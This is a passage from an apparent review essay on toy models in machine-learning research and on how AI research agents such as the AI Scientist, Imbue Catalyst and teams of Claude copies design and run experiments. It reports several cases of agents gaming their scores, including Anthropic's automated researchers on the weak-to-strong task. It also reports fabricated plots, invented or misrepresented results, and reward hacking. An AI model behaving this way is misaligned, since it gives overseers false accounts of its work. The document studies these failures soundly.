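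The starting weights had a strong effect only with weight decay, so a designer had to test them both with and without it to avoid either dismissing them or thinking them powerful on their own. Weight decay alone worked in just two of ten runs, which is odd because all five of Nanda and colleagues' main networks had grokked by about epoch 14,000. The two setups had the same task and number of layers, so they must have differed in some other setting that mattered.

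Removing parts one at a time has the same weakness. If two parts can each do the other's job, each will look unnecessary when it alone is removed. *Not playing around*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine *The Transmitter*, describes a toy network with a single hidden neuron. Its designers showed that silencing one neuron or connection at a time gives an inaccurate picture of how a network works. They developed a method that silences combinations instead, and later applied it to a model with 56 billion parameters.

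The remedy is to vary properties together. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* tests four settings in all 16 combinations of on and off. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) uses phase diagrams, which map how a network behaves across a range of two or more settings, and finds four distinct kinds of learning. The number of combinations grows quickly (ten settings with two values each make 1,024), but toy models need so little compute that a research agent could run grids of this size. The agent would still have to decide which settings to include, because a grid of weight decay and starting weights would not have revealed that rounding errors mattered.

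### A toy model that succeeded because of noise

Even careful human designers can leave in a property that produces the phenomenon for them. Superposition, as defined so far, concerns only how a network stores features. Computation in superposition is a stronger idea, in which a network computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Braun and colleagues built a toy model of something very like it to test their method of splitting a network's weights into components that each perform one computation.

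Their network receives 100 numbers between −1 and 1, most of them zero, and should output x + ReLU(x) for each number x. A residual connection, a path that carries the input around the neurons, supplies the x, which leaves only 50 neurons to compute the 100 ReLU functions. Before the inputs reach the neurons, a fixed random matrix assigns each one a direction in a 1,000-dimensional internal space. The transpose of the same matrix converts the results back into outputs.

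The obvious way to use 50 neurons is to compute 50 of the 100 functions perfectly and ignore the others. When x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, ignoring ReLU(x) gives an average squared error of 1/6. Half of the functions are ignored, so the average over all of them is 1/12, or about 0.083, per active input. The trained network had an error of about 0.06 and treated all 100 inputs alike, so it seemed to be sharing its neurons among more than 50 functions.

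Braun and colleagues called the behaviour "compressed computation" because they suspected that it depended less on the sparsity of the inputs (the probability that each one is zero) than computation in superposition should, but their experiments on the difference were inconclusive. They kept the random matrix fixed to simplify training and the comparison with the 50-neuron solution. They chose 1,000 dimensions because the trained network beat that solution at that size, whereas smaller spaces caused more interference between inputs. Choosing a setting in which the phenomenon appears is normal, but the designer then has to ask what else that setting contributes.

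Bhagat and colleagues asked this in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025), a post on LessWrong. They traced the advantage to the random matrix. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions are nearly perpendicular but still overlap slightly, typically by about 0.03. The residual connection therefore delivers each x mixed with small amounts of the other inputs, and the neurons have to correct for this mixing as well as compute the ReLU functions. Bhagat and colleagues showed that the whole arrangement is equivalent to a plain layer of 50 neurons trained to produce

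ReLU(x) + Mx

where x is now the list of all 100 inputs and M, the mixing matrix, contains the unwanted overlaps.

Writing the setup this way makes M an obvious part to remove. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the trained network no longer beat the 50-neuron solution. When they increased M from zero, the loss fell almost in proportion to M's size, up to a point. The setup still worked when they replaced M with a matrix of random numbers, and when they also made that matrix symmetric, it reproduced the original results almost exactly.

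One remaining defence was that the mixing only helped training find a clever solution, which would then work without it. Braun and colleagues had suspected something similar. To test this, Bhagat and colleagues trained a network with the mixing, then removed the mixing and continued training. The loss immediately rose to the level of the 50-neuron solution or above it, so the network's solution had depended on the noise.

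Extra noise can make the task easier, probably because neurons shared among many inputs leak some of each input into the wrong outputs. All of this leakage is error when the targets are clean, but when they are mixed, the network can learn to make some of it match the targets. The abstract of the paper version reports that the neurons' directions concentrate in a part of the space that M determines, which fits this explanation. But Bhagat and colleagues say that they have not fully worked out how the network does it.

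Bhagat and colleagues also resolved the puzzle about sparsity. Braun and colleagues had tested each network only at the sparsity it was trained on, so training and testing conditions always changed together. Bhagat and colleagues tested every network across the full range of sparsity levels and found two solutions. Networks trained on sparse inputs spread their neurons over all 100 features, while those trained on dense inputs computed about half of the functions well and barely responded to the rest.

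Researchers have since repaired the toy model by removing the mixing and changing the loss function from the square of each error to its fourth power. Removing the mixing alone was not enough, because the network then learned only half of the functions. The fourth power penalizes large errors much more heavily, so ignoring half of the functions produces a high loss. The repaired network handles all 100 functions about equally well, using five to seven neurons for each, with overlap between the sets. The original designers had held the squared error fixed as a standard setting, but it helped determine whether the phenomenon could appear.

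### The right behaviour for the wrong reason

Bhagat and colleagues could expose the problem because they had full access to the toy model and a precise baseline to beat. The usual objection to toy models is that a real network may behave differently, or may behave the same way for a different reason. Checking this requires comparing the toy model with the real network, which is harder. Matching curves isn't enough, because two mechanisms can produce the same curve.

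Liu replies with interpolation, his method of moving in small steps between the toy model and the real network, starting from either end. He compares it to a homotopy, a continuous deformation of one shape into another. If researchers fully understand the toy model and the real network behaves differently, the behaviour must change somewhere along the path between them. By finding that point, they can identify which property is responsible.

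Liu's student had simplified the network and the data together in the diffusion model project, so when the same phenomenon appeared in the toy version, nobody could say what connected the toy version to the full model. Liu's intermediate setting keeps a complex network, such as a U-Net or a diffusion Transformer (two standard designs for image generation), but uses only ten pictures as data. If the phenomenon disappears there, the researchers know that it depends on the richness of the data. If it remains, they can keep the ten pictures and simplify the network next.

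Interpolation improves on a vague worry about transfer by replacing it with a series of experiments, each of which can fail. However, Liu does not report what happened when the student tried it, so the example shows how the method should work but is not evidence that it does. Interpolation is also complicated by interactions, because starting weights that make no difference before weight decay is added can make a large difference afterwards. Researchers who take different paths between the same endpoints may therefore identify different causes.

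A network's mechanism can also change partway along a smooth path. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that small changes in a network's width or attention strength can switch it abruptly from the rotation algorithm to a different way of doing modular addition. Both algorithms solve the task, so a researcher who tracked only accuracy could miss the switch. She would have to measure the mechanism at each step, which is hard to do. In Liu's own example, the student's metric did not carry over to the real model.

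Researchers may not even agree on whether the mechanism has changed. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that, described more abstractly, both kinds of network carry out the same procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders. On this view, the toy model's explanation still holds after the change, but in less detail. A designer therefore has to say beforehand how detailed an explanation she expects to transfer.

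Interpolation also requires that someone can complete every step between the simple and realistic cases. The Transmitter points out that some phenomena emerge only at scale, such as the way deep image networks build up from edges to shapes to objects, so the smallest toy models can't contain them. Liu expects the step from simple to realistic data to be the hardest in his programme, because it requires understanding the data themselves. The designer has to work out what properties photographs and human language have before she can decide which to remove, hold fixed or vary.

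## What agents have done inside settings that people supplied

Research agents have mostly worked in toy models and test beds that people built. A test bed is a synthetic setting where researchers can score different methods against known answers. Judging an agent's ability to design models requires knowing which choices people made before it started.

### The AI Scientist and its grokking template

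*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu et al., 2024) presented one of the first systems meant to carry out machine-learning research from idea to finished paper. A language model proposes an idea and searches a database of papers to see whether anyone has already tried it. Aider, a coding assistant, then edits a template to test the idea in up to five rounds of experiments. Finally, the model writes a paper and an automated reviewer scores it. The system used 2024 language models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, so its failure rates are now mainly of historical interest.

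One of the three templates was for grokking. Its code generated four datasets: addition, subtraction and division modulo 97, and the combination of two reorderings of five objects. It trained a small Transformer on each dataset with three random seeds, and recorded the losses and the number of steps the network needed to answer held-out questions almost perfectly. People had thus chosen the phenomenon, the simplified network and data, and the main measurement. They also supplied one example idea, changing the batch size (the number of training examples used for each weight update) during training. The system could edit any of the code, but in practice its job was to decide what to vary and what else to measure.

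Lu and colleagues print all 50 ideas that Claude 3.5 Sonnet added in one run. Many varied a standard setting, such as network size, the optimiser or the starting weights. Others altered the data, for instance by adding wrong labels or presenting easier sums first. Most of the rest added a quantity to measure, and one was to track the size of the weights alongside accuracy, as Liu had done. None of the 50 involved simplifying the network until someone could read its algorithm from the weights, as Nanda and colleagues had done the year before to explain grokking. The ideas also overlapped. For example, two involved measuring mutual information, and the system labelled both as new.

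The system also rated its own ideas. It scored 48 of the 50 at 9 out of 10 for interest and the other two at 8, although its instructions asked for cautious and realistic ratings. Ratings this similar don't help anyone choose between ideas, which is the part of design that Liu leaves to curiosity and taste.

About half of the ideas became finished papers (25 of 51, counting the human example). The automated reviewer gave them an average score of 3.4. Papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading conference, average about 6 from human reviewers.

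### Two of the grokking papers

Two of the grokking papers that Lu and colleagues single out scored 5, the highest mark in this setting. One compares five ways of setting the starting weights. With Xavier initialisation, the network reached 99% accuracy on held-out additions after 863 steps, compared with 2,363 for the default method. Lu and colleagues describe the paper as a basic investigation with an interesting result. Sakana AI, the Tokyo company behind the system, listed grokking among the areas in which it had discovered "novel contributions".

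The result is hard to interpret because the five methods differ in the size of the starting weights as well as their arrangement. Two years earlier, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark had linked weight size to the delay in grokking, so the obvious control was to start all five networks with the same weight norm. The paper doesn't list the weight norm among its metrics, and its review of earlier work on grokking covers only the original paper by Power and colleagues.

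The measure that people had put in the template caused another problem. It counts steps from the start of training, not from when the network has fitted its training data, so a network that generalised immediately, without grokking at all, would look like a case of very fast grokking. Training also stopped at 7,500 steps, which is exactly the time the paper gives for the default network on the reordering task, so that network may never have reached 99%. The paper also misstates the size of that task's dataset as 120 examples. Five objects have 120 orderings, and therefore 14,400 ordered pairs.

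The other paper sped up generalisation by adding transformed copies of the training questions, such as 5 + 3 for 3 + 5. Lu and colleagues thought it generally well executed, if unsurprising. But the template splits the possible questions into a training half and a test half, so if the split is random, about half of the reversed questions will be test questions. Unless the code filtered these out, the network may have done well on the test sooner because it had seen many of the answers in training. That would be the agent's mistake, because the template's split was sound before the agent added the copies.

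Lu and colleagues warn readers not to take the system's scientific claims at face value and suggest treating its papers as hints for people to follow up. Their favourite idea in this setting connected grokking with the length of the shortest description of the network. The system measured this length by counting the weights above a threshold, barely analysed the result, and included a made-up plot.

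### How much the template did

Outside evaluators found that the system depended heavily on its template. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) needed about 15 hours to write a template, although they had assumed that a prompt would be enough. Their template was for recommender systems rather than grokking. Aider's first round of edits lengthened their code by 8% on average, and later rounds added much less.

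Five of the 12 experiments never ran. In one that did, the system was supposed to compare four values of a setting but kept it at 2 throughout, without detecting the error. It also judged all 12 ideas to be new, including two that Beel and colleagues had supplied and knew were not new. Their test was small, with one template, one dataset and GPT-4o as the only model. Even so, it suggests that being allowed to edit everything made little difference in practice, because the system stayed close to the code it started from.

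*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated review scores rose steadily with newer language models. The later version of their system can also write its own starting code.

### Catalyst and the clustered neurons

Imbue Catalyst, from July 2026, used more recent language models on an even simpler toy model. Imbue trained a network with one hidden layer of 500 ReLU neurons to compute

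x₁ + x₂ + |x₁| + |x₂|

from two input numbers. Since x + |x| equals 2x when x is positive and zero otherwise, the target is the same as 2 ReLU(x₁) + 2 ReLU(x₂). Two neurons could compute it exactly if each responded to just one of the inputs.

Each neuron has two input weights, so you can plot it as a point on a plane and watch it move during training. The weights start at a scale of one millionth. At first the neurons line up along a diagonal, and then suddenly split into two directions, which Imbue calls a bifurcation. During the split, the neurons leave the diagonal in groups, which form separate lines on the plot. Their random starting weights explain why some leave earlier than others, but not why they move together. People at Imbue noticed this grouping and chose it as the phenomenon to explain.

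Catalyst's agents ran experiments and found that the grouping depended on the initial size of the weights, the learning rate and the batch size. The batch size mattered most for the eventual explanation. The original network was trained on ten examples per update. With a larger batch, the groups largely disappeared and most neurons moved independently.

The geometry of ReLU suggests why. A ReLU neuron learns only from the examples that switch it on. If exactly the same examples in a batch switch on two neurons, the update pushes both in the same direction (provided their output weights have the same sign). On the plot, each example corresponds to a line through the origin, and the neurons it switches on lie on one side of that line. Ten lines divide the plane into at most 20 wedges, and the neurons in a wedge move together. A larger batch makes the wedges narrower, so fewer neurons share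 a wedge.

Imbue's researchers used the batch-size clue to draft a rough explanation. Catalyst then filled in the missing parts and tried to refute the explanation. In this first attempt, the agents had found what to vary, but people had inferred a mechanism from the clue.

### A population of competing theories

Imbue then asked whether agents could go directly from a description of the phenomenon to an explanation. Language models could not do this reliably in one attempt. Gemini 3.5 Flash was sometimes on the right track, but Claude Opus 4.8 almost never even connected the phenomenon to batches. No model gave a complete explanation.

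The company therefore built a "theory evolver", which keeps several candidate explanations and improves them over repeated rounds. It works as follows:

1. An agent explores the phenomenon and picks several different ideas. Separate agents develop each idea into a theory, with mathematics or experiments to support it.
2. Review agents, which do not share the writers' context, try to refute each statement and look for gaps.
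3. The system scores the theories and selects some to work on, favouring those with higher scores.
4. Agents usually repair the flaws that the reviewers found in a selected theory. Sometimes they shorten it instead, or write a fundamentally different one.
5. The new theories go through the same review and scoring, then join the population.

Theories developed from different starting ideas do not share experimental results, so agents sometimes have to repeat an experiment. But the separation also makes one early finding less likely to lead every theory to the same explanation.

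After five iterations, runs with Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had all converged on the right mechanism, which many of the initial theories had missed entirely. The best theory from the Sonnet run still had some errors and gaps. A run with Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, did not find a valid explanation.

The change in Opus 4.8 is striking, but the comparison does not show what caused it. The model gained experiments, critics and repeated attempts all at once, so being able to run the network may have mattered more than the evolutionary part. Imbue also judged the theories by hand against an explanation it already had, and counted a theory as right if it had the general mechanism, whatever its details.

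Catalyst's agents contributed more to the explanation than the AI Scientist's did, but people still made the first two design choices. They isolated the grouping of neurons, reduced the problem to two inputs and one hidden layer, and gave the evolver a template named "bifurcation". The agents chose what to vary. Batch size is on any standard list of training settings, so a systematic search would have found its effect. In the evolver runs, the agents also worked out why batch size mattered, which was harder.

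It is still unclear whether the explanation is illuminating in the full sense, because the evidence comes from one very small network. Large networks have far more dimensions and usually train on much larger batches, and larger batches made the grouping disappear in the small network. A next step would be to predict how the number of groups changes with batch size and the number of inputs, then test the prediction in a wider range of networks.

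### What Imbue thinks its agents cannot do

Imbue does not present Catalyst as an autonomous scientist. It says that current agents struggle to establish new frameworks, formalisms or abstractions, which may prevent them from reaching insights that existing frameworks don't make accessible. The clustered-neuron case did not test this limitation, because dividing inputs by which neurons they switch on is a standard way to analyse ReLU networks. Liu's work on grokking did need something new, because he had to turn a vague analogy into a measurable quantity.

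The other main limit is that a good result depends on "asking the right question". The user has to describe the problem specifically and know which directions are worth following, although Catalyst can suggest clarifications along the way. Imbue recommends starting with a narrow problem because very broad questions are still unlikely to produce anything useful. The user therefore largely chooses which phenomenon to study.

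Imbue also warns about invented results, falsified data and reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without doing what the score is meant to measure. Catalyst checks for these problems, but incompletely. Catalyst may also present published findings as its own. The company uses language models heavily at every stage but still advises people to reproduce the results themselves and not to submit them for publication as they are.

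### Claude and the synthetic features

Researchers use a network called a sparse autoencoder to undo superposition. It converts a larger network's activations into a long list of numbers called latents, most of them zero, in the hope that each latent will correspond to one feature. Nobody has a full list of the features in a real language model, so it is hard to tell how many the autoencoder has found. The SynthSAEBench test bed avoids this problem by generating activations from about 16,000 features that its creators defined. They deliberately made the task difficult by including features that overlap in superposition, occur together or form hierarchies.

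In 2026, one of the creators told Claude Opus 4.6 to improve autoencoders on this test bed and left it running overnight. In each "research sprint", Claude proposed an idea, wrote the code, trained an autoencoder for about 20 minutes and wrote a report. The creator sometimes edited the list of ideas to try.

The main score was F1, which is high only if latents are active when their features are present and inactive otherwise. The best existing design had scored 0.88. Claude reached 0.95 by the morning and 0.97 within another day, matching a simple classifier trained on the correct answers. A second score, which compares the directions of the latents with those of the true features, rose from 0.78 to 0.84. The autoencoders had only 4,096 latents for the 16,000 features. When the researcher trained the same number of latents using the true feature values, the second score was about 0.87, so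 Claude had come close to the limit.

The idea that most impressed the researcher came from *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, a 2010 paper that Claude found online. An ordinary sparse autoencoder computes its latents in a single step. Claude's version reconstructs the activations from that first guess, runs the error back through the encoder and adds 0.3 times the result to the guess. The researcher had never heard of the algorithm, though a specialist in the older literature might have thought of using it.

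Some of the other improvements came from the researcher. Claude found two of them as options in the researcher's code, and the task file had also suggested one of these. Claude was good at carrying out such suggestions, but it tended to keep building on the first thing that worked. It was also too confident about its results. In one sprint, a bug kept the experiment from testing anything, but Claude concluded that the idea had failed. It found the mistake only after the researcher told it to check whether the code was running.

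The researcher's main worry was that Claude had fitted its methods too closely to one synthetic model, and the first checks on real language models did little to ease it. On those models, the borrowed algorithm seems to break at the 0.3 setting, and the researcher could not distinguish its effect from noise at smaller values. A proper test of one change can cost more than $1,000 in computing. Someone else had independently given the same task to a group of Claude agents, which reached an F1 of 0.989 with a different method, an autoencoder that drops any latent whose removal would not harm the reconstruction. Quite different mechanisms can therefore score highly on the test bed, and a high score doesn't show which of them will be useful elsewhere.

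People had designed this entire test bed, including the features and their correlations, and Claude varied only the autoencoder. This improved the score but could not show which properties of the data made the borrowed algorithm work. Finding out would require varying the data, and the researcher plans to build a set of synthetic models with different properties. A reader suggested having another copy of Claude search for versions of the data on which the new methods fail, which would be much closer to designing a toy model.

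When the researcher and Claude later tried more than three rounds of correction, the autoencoder reconstructed the activations better but matched the true features less well. The researcher suspects that the extra rounds let the autoencoder exploit correlations and noise from superposition. Someone could test this by isolating the effect in a much smaller model, but a better explanation would not in itself have raised the score that Claude had to improve.

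### Anthropic's automated researchers

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), published in April, describes a larger experiment of this kind. The problem was how a weak AI model can train a stronger one, which serves as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers score a method by the "performance gap recovered":

(trained strong model − weak teacher) / (best possible strong model − weak teacher)

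where each term is a model's performance on the task. A score of 0 means that the strong model does no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means that it reaches its full ability.

Two human researchers spent seven days improving existing methods and scored 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, sharing findings on a forum, and reached 0.97 for about $18,000. Their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which the agents had not worked on while developing it. The second-best method worked on mathematics but worsened results on coding.

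When Anthropic tried the best method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, it found no statistically significant improvement. The gain was 0.5 points, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. Anthropic points out that it tested only one method and used a simple way of scoring, so the trial itself may explain the failure. But it also says that the agents tend to exploit opportunities peculiar to the models and datasets they are given. In the original experiments, those models were a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion.

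Some agents also found ways around the problem. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. Another was supposed to predict whether code was correct but ran the code instead. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries.

As with Catalyst, people defined the problem and the simplified setting. They deliberately chose a problem with a single objective score, which Anthropic acknowledges most alignment problems lack. The agents chose their own methods, though people gave each one a vague starting direction. Without different starting directions, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, but their score was still almost three times that of the human researchers. They also did much worse when they had to follow a prescribed sequence of steps.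 When they could plan their own work, they ran tests that needed few resources before committing to more demanding ones.

### The human work inside the result

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that people should judge AI scientists partly by how much human scientific work "remains hidden in the result". In Catalyst's case, that work includes choosing two inputs, which let people see every neuron on a flat plot, and a batch of ten, without which there would have been little grouping to explain. The agents started with a phenomenon that was known to occur in a network small enough to analyse. An agent that designs its own toy model has no such assurance, and has to decide when to abandon an unpromising one.

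Success in a supplied setting is therefore good evidence that an agent can vary settings and, in Catalyst's case, explain what it finds. It is weak evidence about the earlier choices, because the agent did not have to make them. Failure can also be hard to interpret, because it may come from the setting rather than from a lack of ability. The AI Scientist's reviewer criticised its recommender-system papers for relying on one small dataset, but Beel and colleagues had supplied only one. Anthropic's agents did worse when people gave them a fixed workflow.

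A score can even reward an agent for leaving a flaw in a toy model. In the model of compressed computation, for example, an agent told to beat the 50-neuron solution by as much as possible could have raised its score by increasing the unwanted noise. To discover that the noise was responsible for the advantage, the agent would have had to try removing it, which would have lowered the score.

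## What agents have done when given only a research question

An agent that starts from a question instead of a template has to build its own setting, so the result is better evidence of whether it can design one. People still influence the outcome, because they choose the question and may select the best results. Nobody asked the agents described here for a toy model, but several had to invent data, simplify a problem and decide whether a small experiment had shown anything conclusive, as a designer of toy models must.

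### Tree search in place of a template

Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) built a second version of the AI Scientist to fix two weaknesses of the first. The first version needed people to supply a new template for every topic, and its experiments were often short-sighted because each code change built directly on the previous one. The second version receives a broad theme, consults a database of papers while forming ideas, writes its own experimental code, and organises its experiments as a branching tree.

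Each node in the tree is one experiment, with a plan, code, results and plots. A language model writes the plan and the code, and the system runs it. If the code crashes, or if a model that can read images flags a plot as unclear, the system marks the node as faulty. It then extends several nodes at a time, sometimes repairing a faulty one and otherwise improving those that a language model ranks highest. The work passes through four stages: a minimal prototype, the tuning of settings such as the learning rate, the main experiments, and ablations, which remove components to see what each contributes. The best node from each stage is the starting point for the next.

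The system keeps several branches open, so it can drop a poor approach without losing everything else. But the ranking depends partly on performance, which is a doubtful guide for a toy model. If the system tuned a network on modular addition this way, it might choose settings at which the network generalises immediately, leaving no grokking to explain. The system also suggests making the main experiments more complex if they finish well within the time allowed, which works against simplicity.

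Yamada and colleagues state that the new version "eliminates the reliance on human-authored code templates". The blogger lovkush, who had been experimenting with the first version, disputes this in *Are Sakana lying about the independence on code templates?*. The first prompt in the published list requires the model's proposal to be feasible "starting from the provided codebase". The released software also includes files that load data and train a network on them, apparently meant for this step.

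lovkush concludes that the claim is literally false, but also that human code matters much less than before. A template for the first version was a complete experiment on a particular question, whereas the new files are generic enough for many questions. The post followed a quick reading, and its author allows for a misunderstanding. In their 2026 article in *Nature*, Yamada and colleagues describe the template-free mode as one in which the system can write its starting code itself. Both accounts could be right if people supplied generic code for the idea stage and the system wrote the experiments.

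The dispute matters less for the design of toy models, because generic training code leaves the phenomenon, the data and most of the measurements open. This freedom has drawbacks, though. In a note that lovkush quotes from the project's GitHub page, the developers say that the second version succeeds less often than the first and does not necessarily write better papers, especially when the first has a strong template.

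### An agent's own synthetic task

One of the system's papers comes close to presenting a toy model. It concerns compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. For example, someone who can work out 3 + 4 and 5 × 2 can also work out 3 + 5 × 2. The system hypothesised that neural networks would get better at this if the loss included an extra term penalising large changes between a network's representations of one token and the next.

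The original plan was to use SCAN and COGS, two existing synthetic datasets for testing compositional generalisation, then real tasks such as translation. The finished paper used only artificial arithmetic expressions. The main network was an LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one token at a time. The system compared training with and without the penalty, varied the length of the expressions and the complexity of the operators, and also tried an LSTM with attention. People chose the broad theme, but the system decided what to isolate, remove and vary.

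The penalty brought no significant improvement and sometimes hindered training. Generalisation was worse on more complex expressions, with or without the penalty. Yamada and colleagues thought the arithmetic task suited the hypothesis, but they found in its code that the training and test sets overlapped by about 57%, a serious flaw in an experiment on new combinations. If 57% of the test questions had appeared in training and the network had memorised their answers, a gain of 10 points on new expressions would have raised the overall score by only 4.3 points.

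The paper's description of the penalty was also misleading. The penalty applied to the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual tokens before the network combines them. Readers could easily think it applied to the LSTM's hidden state, its running summary of the sequence so far, and one workshop reviewer described it that way. A token normally has the same input embedding wherever it occurs, so the penalty would push "3" and "+" towards similar representations whenever they appeared side by side. This makes symbols harder to tell apart, which may be why training sometimes suffered. Pushing neighbouring tokens together also has no obvious connection with combining familiar parts.

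The LSTM with attention reached 100% accuracy, but this result depended on the task being easy, and accuracy fell significantly when Yamada and colleagues made the expressions more complex. The model also clearly outperformed the plain LSTM, contrary to the paper's claim.

Even without these errors, the experiment would have explained little. The system started with a remedy to test rather than a failure to explain, and all the workshop reviewers asked for a clearer reason why the remedy should work. The experiment showed that one penalty failed to help one kind of network on one task, which gives no prediction to check in a larger network. The system used the arithmetic expressions to test a method, and the overlap made them a poor test.

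### How people selected the papers

The paper passed peer review with scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10 at "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop invited negative results, so a paper reporting a failed remedy fit it well. It accepted about 70% of submissions. Two other papers from the system did not pass. Yamada and colleagues withdrew the successful paper after the review, as arranged with the organisers.

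The system produced about 20 ideas when prompted with the workshop's theme. Yamada and colleagues then changed the prompt to favour practical applications and obtained about 20 more. They chose three ideas for their fit with the theme and potential interest, ran each several times with different random seeds, and submitted the best manuscript for each. They did not edit the ideas, code or text.

Yamada and colleagues compare this selection to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit. The comparison is reasonable, but a professor who picks three ideas out of 40 supplies some of the judgement about what is worth studying. The *Nature* article lists narrower criteria: fit with the theme, code that ran and correctly implemented the idea, and correct formatting. Yamada and colleagues were testing whether the system could produce at least one paper that survived review, not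 how often it would, so the experiment cannot show how good the average idea was. They thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

### Two questions with known answers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a method they call shadow evaluation. An agent works on the research question of an unpublished paper, so it cannot look up the answer, and the paper's authors grade its work as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues ran one main attempt at each question and published the grades, so the results were not a selection of the best attempts.

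The first question was whether people can describe a language model's persona as a position in a "trait space" and control it by changing the model's weights. The second was about networks such as TabPFN, which classify the rows of a table by comparing them with labelled examples, without further training. The agent had to design a method to detect when such a network becomes less accurate on new, unlabelled data, and show why the method depends on a property specific to these networks.

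Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in API credits, separate credits for GPU experiments, and full web access. The researchers wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches. The agents chose the hypotheses, data and measurements, and did all the engineering, including repairing a set of rented machines that kept crashing. But the researchers gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 (reject) and the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6 (strong reject).

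### Small datasets and large conclusions

The agents began well, with initial hypotheses that both sets of authors found similar to their own early ideas. But the agents then tested these hypotheses on datasets that were too small or too convenient, and dropped them when the tests failed.

The persona agent chose five traits: formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical. It found they were largely independent, but it had picked traits that were nearly independent to begin with. Its own final reviewer called them "the friendliest possible case". David Africa, who wrote the human review, noted that the results did not hold when the agent used ten traits. He wanted a principled choice of traits, such as the five broad dimensions psychologists use to describe personality.

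The measurement had a similar problem. The agent trained a model on text typical of a trait, then scored the trait by counting words from a list associated with it. A model could score well by picking up vocabulary without becoming more cautious or cheerful in any other way. The agent also failed to make its models behave harmfully, so it could not properly test whether the traits influenced such behaviour. Africa attributed much of this to the training texts, which were few and which the agent had written or generated with a model.

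The TabPFN agent used real tables but created most of the changes in them artificially. It considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that signals from inside the network offer no advantage. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, knew from experience that the signals it had tried do not work, but he called inferring from a few failures that no signal can work "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The agent's alternative detector, which did not use the network's internals, scored 0.76 on artificial changes and 0.60 on real ones, where 0.5 is chance.

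Another of its main conclusions was that a detector cannot detect a change in the relation between inputs and labels when the inputs stay the same. To create such a change, the agent shifted every class label by one. The detector never sees the labels of the new data, so if the agent changed only those labels, no method could have detected the change, and the result followed from the experiment's design.

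These mistakes matter for toy models, which also use small, artificial data. A method's failure in a simplified setting may be due to the simplification, so it does not show that the method would fail elsewhere. Before generalizing, the agents needed some reason to think that their data retained what mattered in the real problem.

### Five recurring failures

Kirgis and colleagues identify five failures from the agents' logs: poor judgement about what counts as publishable research, uncreative responses to flaws in the research design, failure to abandon dead ends, poor awareness of time and money, and drift from instructions.

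The first two are clearest in how the agents used criticism. Each agent could send its draft to outside AI reviewing tools and to a fresh copy of the model that saw only the paper. In about 15 rounds, the agents' own reviewers never recommended acceptance. They raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, including the one about hand-picked traits, but listed them among many minor ones. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. Africa observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

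The agents could also start again by giving a new subagent a clean context, with no record of the failed approaches, but they rarely used subagents for this purpose. The task may be partly responsible, because it required a paper and did not allow an agent to report that it had found nothing worth publishing.

Both agents spent less than half of their API credits, although they could check their budgets at any time. The persona agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration with three methods, but it stopped after five hours, when a quick test of the first method gave some positive results. Kirgis and colleagues had tried to prevent early stopping by requiring 48 hours of exploration before writing, unless a subagent judged that less was enough. Both final papers exceeded the page limit.

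The agents were careful about whether individual results were correct, but much less careful about whether their experiments could answer the research question. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. In five cases a subagent invented or misrepresented results, and the main agent caught the error each time. When a replication seemed to overturn the TabPFN agent's negative finding, the agent rechecked the statistics and found a mistake.

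### A second model and the limits of the test

To check whether the software around the model was responsible, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents. This agent found and used a dataset with real changes, a clear improvement, but its experiments were still too small and it made no original contribution. It also made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending all $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. Most of the money was already gone when it began testing a candidate solution at a larger scale.

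Two research questions are too few to say how often agents fail. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, and that one member of the team co-wrote the TabPFN paper. Kirgis and colleagues have released the reviews so that other experts can judge for themselves, along with the detailed logs where the original paper is public.

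The original authors had months and used far more computing power than the agents. More time would probably not have changed the outcome, because the agents left resources unused and the reviewers objected mainly to the agents' choices rather than the number of experiments. Better models might change it. In earlier trials with Opus 4.8's reasoning switched off, the papers were so poor that Kirgis and colleagues did not send them to the authors. The planned follow-up covers more papers and uses GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, a successor to Opus 4.8. It will also use Fable 5, whose abilities in frontier AI research Anthropic deliberately limits, if the team can get suitable access.

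Kirgis and colleagues also point to concurrent work by Ahmed and colleagues, who apply a similar test to the natural sciences. Specialised agents write full papers, and experts compare them with an original. This comparison lacks the two features that distinguish a shadow evaluation, because the originals were already published and the experts had not written them.

### What weak scientific taste looks like

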